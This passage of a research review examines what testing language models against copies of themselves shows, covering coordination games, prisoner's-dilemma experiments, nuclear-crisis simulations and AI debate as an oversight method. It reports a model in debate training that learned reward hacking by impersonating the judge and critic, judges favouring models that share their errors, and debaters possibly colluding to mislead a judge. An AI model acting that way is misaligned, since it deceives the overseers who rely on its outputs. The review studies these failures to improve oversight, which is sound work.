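| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 4.5 / 2.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 / 4.7 | 4.9 / 4.3 | 6.3 / 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 / 5.6 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 6.1 / 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 / 7.3 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 8.2 / 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 / 7.0 | 7.1 / 6.9 | 8.4 / 8.0 |

With nine cards and perfect memory, agents trained by standard self-play and GPT-6 Astra both score 7.5 when paired with copies of themselves. When paired across runs, the self-play agents score 1.6, while GPT-6 Astra scores 7.3. In the imperfect-memory version, pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored higher than that across runs.

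### What the copies were good for

The language models had no independently written partners to test with while they worked, so their only test results came from games between copies. They differed in how they used those results. They were instructed to aim for a high score with independently written partners and to treat the self-play score as only "a useful competence diagnostic".

To test how much this aim mattered, Chirra and colleagues told the same models, with the same time and tools, to maximise the self-play score instead. The more capable models then scored higher with themselves but also had a larger gap. Feedback from copies can therefore lead to brittle or flexible policies, depending on whether the designer treats the self-play score as a check or as the goal.

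Games between copies were useful for exposing bugs, since a policy that can't deliver a dish with its own copy won't deliver one with a stranger either. Revising the policy after such games improved the cross-play score over the model's first attempt in all 30 combinations of model and game that the team compared. On the simple demonstration layout, for example, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 148 to 191.

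The models also drew on an idea of what a stranger might do, which the copies couldn't supply. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners and tested its policy with them. On the simple grounded layout, one of GPT-6 Astra's policies watches the shared pot and presses the recipe button when a new batch is due or when the other cook adds a wrong ingredient. The display means the same thing to everyone, so the two cooks don't need a private code to communicate.

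Memory of the benchmark is unlikely to be the main reason the models' policies scored well in cross-play. Both Claude models that the team questioned could name all six layouts, but GPT-6 Astra could name none, and its policies still had higher cross-play scores than every earlier method. On two new layouts that the team designed, standard self-play scored 90 and 80 with itself but 31 and 36 across seeds. GPT-6 Astra's policies scored 74 and 81 with themselves, and 66 and 77 across runs.

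These models may also work well together because they learned from similar text and so tend toward the same solutions. Policies from different companies' models also worked together, which is equally consistent with this explanation and with real flexibility. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared knowledge may help, and point out that people also rely on it when they cooperate with strangers. But shared knowledge doesn't help an agent work with partners who lack it.

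The ability is also recent and limited to strong models. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna scored 54 with itself but 8 across runs on the simple test-time layout.

### Are different seeds different enough?

Almost all of these cross-play scores come from pairing runs of one method. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* that this test isn't rigorous, because the agents share an architecture and so may have implicit knowledge of each other. Agents from separate designers would also run on different code, and small coding choices can affect what an agent learns.

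Wolski and colleagues tested the second worry in August 2026. They made 22 implementations of Other-Play for Yokai, varying details such as the network type, the initial weights and how the learning rate changes, and trained each with 8 seeds. Half of the implementations scored below 5 with themselves, so the team discarded them as incompetent. Among the other 11, agents from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

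For this method in this game, then, changing the code adds no meaningful loss beyond what changing the seed already causes. It is less clear whether this would hold for independent designers, because one team produced all 22 versions by changing settings of the same learning algorithm. Separate teams might interpret the description of Other-Play differently or list different symmetries. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other games and methods.

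Hanabi provides a harder test, because there are bots that play like people. The AH2AC2 benchmark includes bots trained on more than 147,000 games between humans. The Will-Hanabi bot, which enthusiasts wrote, follows the H-group conventions, a published set of rules for giving and reading hints that many human players use. Chirra and colleagues paired agents with both:

| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
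|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the H-group rules | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid of self-play and GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

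A larger entropy bonus almost closed the gap between seeds, raising the cross-play score from 15.63 to 24.43, but it didn't improve scores with bots that had learned from people. The separate runs had evidently converged on a way of playing that those bots didn't share. A high cross-play score between seeds therefore shows only that a method gives consistent results, though a low one is good evidence that the method will fail with strangers.

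Off-Belief Learning does well with the AH2AC2 bots and badly with the Will-Hanabi bot, so even partners described as "human-like" can require different things of an agent. An agent can hardly be expected to guess rules that people agreed on beforehand, and the simplest solution is to supply them. When Claude Fable 5.1 was given the H-group rules, its score with the Will-Hanabi bot rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself.

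The hybrid in the last row trains a network by ordinary self-play but rewards it for choosing the same actions as code that GPT-6 Astra wrote from those rules. The code determines which conventions the network uses, and self-play makes the network better at using them. Compared with standard self-play, the hybrid scores slightly lower when paired with itself but does far better with both kinds of bot.

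### When cross-play matches self-play

Self-play doesn't always leave a gap between how agents perform with copies of themselves and how they perform with strangers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026) describes NOMAD, a method that adapts a simulated driver to a new city. It starts with a policy that imitates human drivers in one city, such as Boston. The policy then practises by self-play on a map of another city, such as Singapore, with a penalty for moving too far from the original human-like driving. The share of cars that reach their goal in Singapore rises from 42% to over 90%.

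The team trained five versions with different seeds and tested them together at 48 stages of training in three pairs of cities. Average success rates in self-play and cross-play never differed by more than half a percentage point. The researchers credit the shared human-driving policy, which gives every run the same starting point and keeps it from drifting. The penalty for inhuman play in Diplomacy uses the same idea.

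The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the paper reports no cross-play between drivers trained without the human policy. The task may also require little coordination, which would leave few situations where drivers with different conventions could conflict. Half of the test scenes in Singapore have three vehicles or fewer. Most of NOMAD's remaining failures are cars that run out of time, and only 0.7% of episodes involve a collision.

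In another test, only one car used NOMAD, while the others replayed the recorded movements of real drivers. NOMAD's success rate fell, though it still did much better than the policy that hadn't adapted. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues attribute the fall to lost conventions. For example, a merge that works when the other car makes room may fail when it doesn't. But the replayed cars couldn't brake or make room in response to NOMAD, as human drivers often would. The team would have to test NOMAD with human-like drivers that react to it to find out whether the conventions differ.

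## What does cooperation between copies of a language model show?

Language models now act for people whose interests differ, for example when they negotiate a price or use a service that many users share. To test how well models cooperate in such settings, researchers have them play small games in which helping the other player lowers a player's own payoff. A copy is an unusual partner because it tends to make the same choice as the model, so two copies may cooperate even if the model would help nobody else.

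### Why a copy is a special partner

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma with points instead of prison years. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

Let *p* be the probability that an agent cooperates and *q* the probability that its partner does. If they choose independently in a single round, the agent's average score is

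1 + 2q − p.

Cooperating more lowers an agent's score against any given stranger, because *q* doesn't depend on *p*. In a mirror match, where the agent plays a copy of itself, *q* equals *p*, so its score is 1 + *p* and rises as it cooperates more.

The correlation can also influence the model's decision if the model knows or suspects that it faces a copy. Philosophers disagree about whether the correlation should matter. Under causal decision theory, a player considers only what its choice causes, and since the choice can't change what the copy does, the player defects. Under evidential decision theory, a player also treats its choice as evidence about what others will do. A player who is certain that the copy will match its choice expects 2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

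A player can accept the evidential argument without caring about its partner. A completely selfish player who accepts the argument will cooperate with a copy and defect against a stranger.

The same reasoning extends to partners who are only similar. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) consider a partner who switches along with the player with probability *b* and otherwise stays put. If both start out defecting, a player who switches to cooperating averages 2*b* instead of 1, so switching is better when *b* is above one half. This threshold depends on what the player expects from a partner who doesn't match. If such a partner always does the opposite, cooperating averages 2*b* and defecting averages 3 − 2*b*, so the threshold rises to three quarters.

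### A program that cooperates only with its copies

Economists and computer scientists worked out the extreme case in games where each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before choosing. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004) all describe the same program for the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Later papers call it CliqueBot.

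Two CliqueBots cooperate and score 2 each. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it and hold its score to at most 1. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this argument to show that the pair is a *program equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Mutual cooperation is thus stable between programs that read each other's code, although it isn't in the ordinary game.

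The table gives the row program's score in each match. The "reworded" CliqueBot follows the same rule in slightly different code.

| | CliqueBot | CliqueBot, reworded | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot, reworded** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Always cooperate** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

CliqueBot and "always cooperate" each score 2 when playing a copy of themselves. With every other partner, CliqueBot scores the same as "always defect", including 3 points against a program that always cooperates. It defects even against a program that follows the same rule, unless the code matches exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two versions, one written in C++ and the other in Python, that defect against each other.

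Some programs cooperate more widely without letting others exploit them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does, so its choice depends on the opponent's behavior, not its exact code. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulation cooperates outright. Every program further up the chain then cooperates too.

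This program also scores 2 with its copy. A tester who saw only mirror matches couldn't tell whether an agent cooperates with everyone, with anyone who cooperates back, or only with copies of itself.

Language models can judge such programs from their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time. But a model that plays directly, without submitting a program, can't inspect its partner's weights, so it has to rely on the information in its prompt about the other player and on how that player behaves.

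### Telling a model how similar its partner is

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and varied only the prompt, which gave the other player's similarity to the model as a figure between 0% and 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

With the similarity figure included, six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, around the thresholds calculated above. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but never cooperated at 100%. Each rate comes from only ten answers, which is enough to detect a change from never to always but not small differences.

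The models' written reasoning fits the evidential argument. The models nearly always mentioned their own payoff and seldom mentioned the welfare of both players. At high similarity, up to 96% of the explanations included the idea that similar reasoners will make the same choice. Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of why a model acts, but the models' behaviour also supports the evidential explanation, since a model with general goodwill would have cooperated even at 0% similarity.

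Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated more at high similarity scores even when the prompt said the scores came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored these random scores, but at 100% similarity one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two-thirds. A model may therefore cooperate with a copy because of how the prompt describes the copy, whether or not their choices are linked.

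This may become more common. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

### The "yourself" label

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a 20-round public goods game to test whether a model behaves differently when it is told it is playing itself. In each round, every player receives 10 points and puts any number of them into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. With two players, each contributed point returns 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 points, but their combined score is highest when both contribute everything.

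In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent as another AI agent. In the other, it gave the model's own name as the opponent's, so GPT-4o was told it was playing GPT-4o. This was false, since no model played a copy in these studies. The prompts also told each model to prioritise the collective good, told it to maximise its own points, or gave neither instruction.

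The table shows how much the "yourself" label changed the average contribution per round when both players had the same instruction. A plus sign means the model contributed more when it was told it was playing itself.

| Model | Study 1, collective | Study 1, selfish | Study 2, collective | Study 2, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
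| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In Study 1 the label made models with the collective instruction less generous and models with the selfish instruction more generous. (One sentence in the paper has the selfish pairs contributing less, but the paper's own averages and its conclusion both have them contributing more.)

The increase for selfish models may be due to a difference in the prompts. In the full Study 1 prompts in the paper's appendix, the selfish prompt with the "yourself" label lacks the instruction to be selfish. The shorter version in the main text includes it, so it isn't clear which version the models received. If they received the appendix version, the comparison was partly between models with and without that instruction. The effect almost disappeared in Study 2, where both printed prompts contain the instruction.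 That fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Long and Teplica also reworded the rules, stopped asking for reasons and stopped reminding the models each round whom they were playing. They think the missing reminders may account for the weaker effect.

In Study 3, four real copies of one model played together with the same instruction, and the prompt called the other players either AIs or copies by name. With the collective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to almost 2.5 points more per round when the prompt called the others copies, and Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 points more. The same label had lowered both models' contributions in Study 1. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more under the copy label, Llama 4 contributed less, and Sonnet 4 showed no significant change. None of GPT-4o's differences was significant.

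The experiments differed in more than whether the label was true, so their results don't establish that models respond differently to a true label than to a false one. With four players and the same factor of 1.6, each contributed point returns only 0.4 to the contributor, a net loss of 0.6 instead of 0.2. The players also learn less about who contributed what. Copies may amplify the label's effect too. If the label makes one copy more generous in the first round, it probably does the same to the other three, and all four then respond to a fuller pool. A cleaner experiment would keep the group size fixed and test each label with both copies and strangers.

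Study 3 shows that the result of a mirror match can depend on whether the players are told they are playing copies of themselves, even when the four copies are the same. A tester should therefore report how the prompt described the other players.

### The most generous model against itself

Tewolde and colleagues tested every pairing of six models, including each model with itself, in the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas. They prompted each model to maximise its own points. In the unmodified games, the five newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in a public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time.

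At these rates, the prisoner's dilemma formula 1 + 2q − p gives two copies of GPT-4o an average of about 1.5 points each and two copies of a newer model 1.0, so GPT-4o would rank first in mirror matches. Against a newer model, however, GPT-4o would average about 0.5 and its opponent 2.0. In the actual results, averaged over all pairings and games, GPT-4o scored lowest of the six models and was the only one to do worse than if everyone had defected.

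The study is mainly about whether changing the rules can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. In the table, 0 is the average score if everyone defects and 1 is the average if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that score above average become more common.

| Change to the game | Average over all pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
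| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner for many rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner each round, with that partner's record | 0.32 | – |
| The same, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | – |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Cooperation was much more common when the same two players met repeatedly than when partners changed. Two copies that play each other for many rounds are in the easier situation, so their cooperation is weak evidence that agents would cooperate when they keep meeting new partners.

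A match between copies can also hide a model's tendency to overpay in contracts. In the games with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 over all pairings, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. Between two copies, an excessive payment goes from one to the other and cancels out of the average, so a model that gives away too much would look as good as one that bargains well.

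### When users copy whatever earns more

A developer might still want to know how a society of one model's agents would fare. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games and turn them into code. The games were a public goods game, one in which at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and one in which players share a resource that runs out if they take too much. For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one.

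Willis and colleagues then formed groups of up to 256 players using strategies generated by one model, with every proportion of collective to selfish strategies. They call this self-play, although the players were different strategies from the same model, not exact copies. They measured each group's welfare from 0%, the lowest total score the game allows, to 100%, the highest.

Testing a model only against copies of itself can reveal problems. In the public goods game, groups of Claude's or GPT's strategies did badly once the share of collective strategies dropped to around 40%, and all-selfish GPT groups came close to the worst possible result. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, because its selfish strategies still contributed fairly often. But with 64 players sharing the resource, Gemini's groups reached only 50% even when every strategy was collective.

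The test leaves open which mixture of strategies people would actually use. To study that, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After every round of games, each user compares results with a randomly chosen peer and adopts the peer's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(peer's payoff − own payoff)),

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. A user whose peer earned the same switches half the time, and one whose peer earned as much more as possible switches about 73% of the time. The table shows the end of 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs.

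| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games. The public goods game shows why group size matters. A player who contributes gives up 1 point and gets back 2/n points in a group of *n*, so the net loss is 0.5 points in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues add that small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective users, who then earn enough for others to copy them.

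In the public goods game, GPT's selfish strategies did worst when they played only each other, but they also spread the most among users. In groups of 64, 65% of users ended up with selfish GPT strategies and 16% with selfish Gemini ones. Strategies that contribute little do well while others still contribute, but do badly once everyone uses them. A developer who tested each model only against its own strategies would prefer Gemini, but users who imitate successful peers would mostly end up with GPT.

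The simulation shows where this kind of imitation leads, but it doesn't predict what real users will do. They may stay with a familiar product or care about more than their payoff. The simulated strategies also can't communicate or build reputations. The final numbers depend on how strongly users respond to payoffs, although large groups remained riskier in the variations Willis and colleagues tried.

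### One mirror game each in a nuclear crisis

Cooperation can also mean holding back from a fight. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announce an intention, then simultaneously choose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Their choice may differ from what they announced. The side that escalates further usually gains territory, and a side wins if its lead is large enough.

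Each model played six games against each of its two rivals and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. Claude won 67% of its 12 games against rivals, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini won 33%. Payne rightly leaves the games against copies out of these win rates.

The three mirror games went very differently:

- Claude's copies crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. One copy was close to defeat on turn 5 but won by threatening the other side's cities.
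- GPT-5.2's copies played all 40 turns. Neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, while one slowly lost territory.
- Gemini's copies crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 1 and finished on turn 9.

The three mirror games used different scenarios. Claude's was about a rising power and a declining one, GPT-5.2's about keeping the trust of allies, and Gemini's about a resource that went to whoever held more territory at a deadline. The differences in results could therefore come from the scenarios as well as the models, so these games are not enough to conclude that GPT-5.2 is the safe model.

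GPT-5.2's games against rivals show two things that its mirror game did not. In the four games without a deadline, it was again restrained, and it lost all four. A copy that is just as restrained doesn't exploit restraint, so this weakness was unlikely to appear in the mirror game. In the allies scenario, GPT-5.2's game against Claude escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base and ended after 19 turns.

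With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games against rivals and used nuclear weapons in every one. Its game against a copy of itself had no deadline, so it couldn't show how the model's behaviour changes under one. The problem was the choice of scenario, since two copies playing with a deadline might well have behaved the same way.

Payne also uses Claude's mirror game to argue that leaders who find each other's threats credible may escalate faster. That is possible, but one seven-turn game is weak evidence for it, especially as the simulation includes accidents that sometimes make a player's nuclear move more extreme. At least one such accident happened in 18 of the 21 games.

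Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings, and the problem is worst for the mirror games. If two copies of GPT-5.2 escalated to nuclear war in half of their games, a tester who ran only one game would still have an even chance of seeing no nuclear war. To show with 95% confidence that they escalate this far in fewer than one game in ten, a tester would need 29 games in a row without nuclear war.

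## What does a debate between two copies of one model test?

In the games described so far, testers wanted to know how well the players did. In *AI debate*, two AI systems argue over a question in front of a less capable judge, and the aim is for the judge to reach the right answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. An equally knowledgeable opponent could point out the flaws. In its simplest form the game goes like this:

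1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss, and both train by self-play to win.

Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, so Alice has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after about 30 splits her claim is about a single number, which the judge can check.

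Irving and colleagues prove that with optimal play, debate lets a judge with limited computing time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters don't play optimally, but the researchers hoped self-play would bring them close, as it seemed to in Go. In practice, debate's success depends on the researchers' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

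The debaters are deliberately copies of one model, because a debater who is much more persuasive than its opponent may win whichever side it defends. Two copies are equally persuasive, so the verdict should depend on what they are defending. The true side has the advantage if true claims are easier to defend, but the false side has it if the judge finds some kinds of falsehood more convincing than the truth.

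### Why the debaters' win rate says nothing about the judge

Suppose a coin toss decides which copy defends the true answer, and the judge picks the true answer with probability *j*. A copy wins if it has the true side and the judge is right, or if it has the false side and the judge is wrong. Its chance of winning is

½·j + ½·(1 − j) = ½.

Over 1,000 debates, each copy can expect these results:

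| Judge's accuracy | Wins with the true side | Wins with the false side | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 275 of 500 | 225 of 500 | 500 |
| 95% | 475 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 500 |

Each copy wins half of its debates no matter how accurate the judge is, so a tester has to count wins by side. The judge's accuracy is the share of debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer wins, and measuring it requires questions with known answers.

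In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. The judges chose a statement both before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
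| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma-3-4B and the human judges were statistically significant. (The human judges started below 50% because Carro and colleagues made sure that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic.) The debaters were the same throughout, but the judges' accuracy after the debate ranged from 47.5% to 96.0%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy of 79% after the debate would look like a success for debate if we didn't know that it had scored 85% before.

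The same approach works for tracking progress in training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) measured debaters' skill by their win rates against debaters from other stages of training. To test whether debate helped, it measured the judge's accuracy in debates between copies, which rose by 4 percentage points after training.

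### Using the 50% to test confidence

A debate between two copies of one model can test how well the model judges its own chances of winning. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate copies of themselves on six policy motions. Each copy privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches. Since exactly one copy can win, the tester knows in advance that accurate estimates must average 50% across the two sides, whoever the judge is.

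Each copy was told that its opponent was equally capable, but the copies' estimates of their own chance of winning averaged 64.1% after the first speech and 75.2% after the last. In 35% of the debates, both copies ended above 75%. When the copies were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. A copy may have good reason to raise its estimate if its opponent argues badly, but the opponent should then lower its own. An increase in the average therefore means that the models overrated their own arguments.

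The 50.0% average also hides differences between models. After the first speech, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave itself a 36% chance of winning on average and GPT-4o mini 57%, although the prompt gave both the right number. These are older models, and newer ones may be better calibrated. The motions had no known right answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether debate leads a judge to the truth, but its results are a good reason for judges to ignore how confident a debater sounds.

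### What two copies can both miss

Debate relies on one copy pointing out flaws in the other's argument, so it can't correct a mistake that both copies make. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can watch a second copy of AlphaZero reply, let the two play to the end and count the score. The ring attack on KataGo is a counterexample. If two copies of the 2022 KataGo played on from a position with an endangered ring, the side that could capture it would probably play elsewhere, and the novice would conclude that the ring had been safe.

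A copy may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose Alice presents a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion, with one faulty step that neither copy can identify. If the judge has time to check only one step, Bob has to guess, and he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the fault. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes different rules. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the honest side can win without locating the exact fault. The paper's guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, including that both sides play close to optimally, which language models may not learn to do.

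Two copies might also cooperate to mislead the judge instead of exposing each other's mistakes.

Finally, the judge may make the same mistakes as the copies. An AI judge is often trained on much the same text as the debaters, so it may accept a false claim that they also accept, or reject a correct objection to that claim.

### How similar are the mistakes of different models?

Two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes have nothing in common, so researchers have to correct for chance. If each of two models is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. A standard measure, *error consistency*, compares the actual agreement with this figure:

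κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 94% of questions, κ is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67. κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for two copies that answer without randomness.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined the measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, so that it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gives to each answer. Nine language models then judged the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble accurate judges. After correcting for accuracy, the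 correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was 10 percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or an architecture. Both studies predate the current models and rely largely on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often a judge in a debate shares the debaters' mistakes. But they suggest that the problem won't disappear as models improve. It may be worst when the previous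 generation of a model judges the next, which is the most convenient arrangement for a developer.

### Training one model to debate itself

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested almost exactly this arrangement at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and *reward hacking* is learning to please the judge without doing the task better. The team trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems like those in school competitions, and it filled both roles:

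- As "Alice", the model solves a problem.
- As "Bob", it reads Alice's solution and criticises it.

The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and it didn't change during training. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

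They compared this with training in which the judge saw Alice's solution but no critique from Bob. Alice quickly learned to exploit the judge by inserting remarks in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't taking part. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such impersonations. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

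With Bob, these tricks didn't appear, and the judge's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% with direct rewards for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The judge model itself solved only 66.7% of the problems.

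The gain at the peak is small. The more important difference came afterwards, when accuracy fell without Bob but held up with him. A developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use. The evidence comes from three training runs without Bob and four with him. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the difference at the peak by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

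The result also depended on a word limit. In early experiments without one, Bob soon won almost every debate by writing long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. Throughout, Alice's and Bob's rewards for each debate added up to 1 (leaving aside penalties for length and format), so the model's average reward over the two roles was one half whether or not Bob was fooling the judge.

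A steady split can hide changes in both players, as in Territory Paint Wars. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%, with no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies. All these versions came from one training run, so the tests don't show how Bob would do against an unfamiliar solver.

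A further experiment suggests that Bob was limited less by shared blind spots than by difficulty convincing the judge that a wrong answer was wrong. He learned to say correctly whether a solution was right reasonably well when the team rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

### When the critic learns to fool the judge

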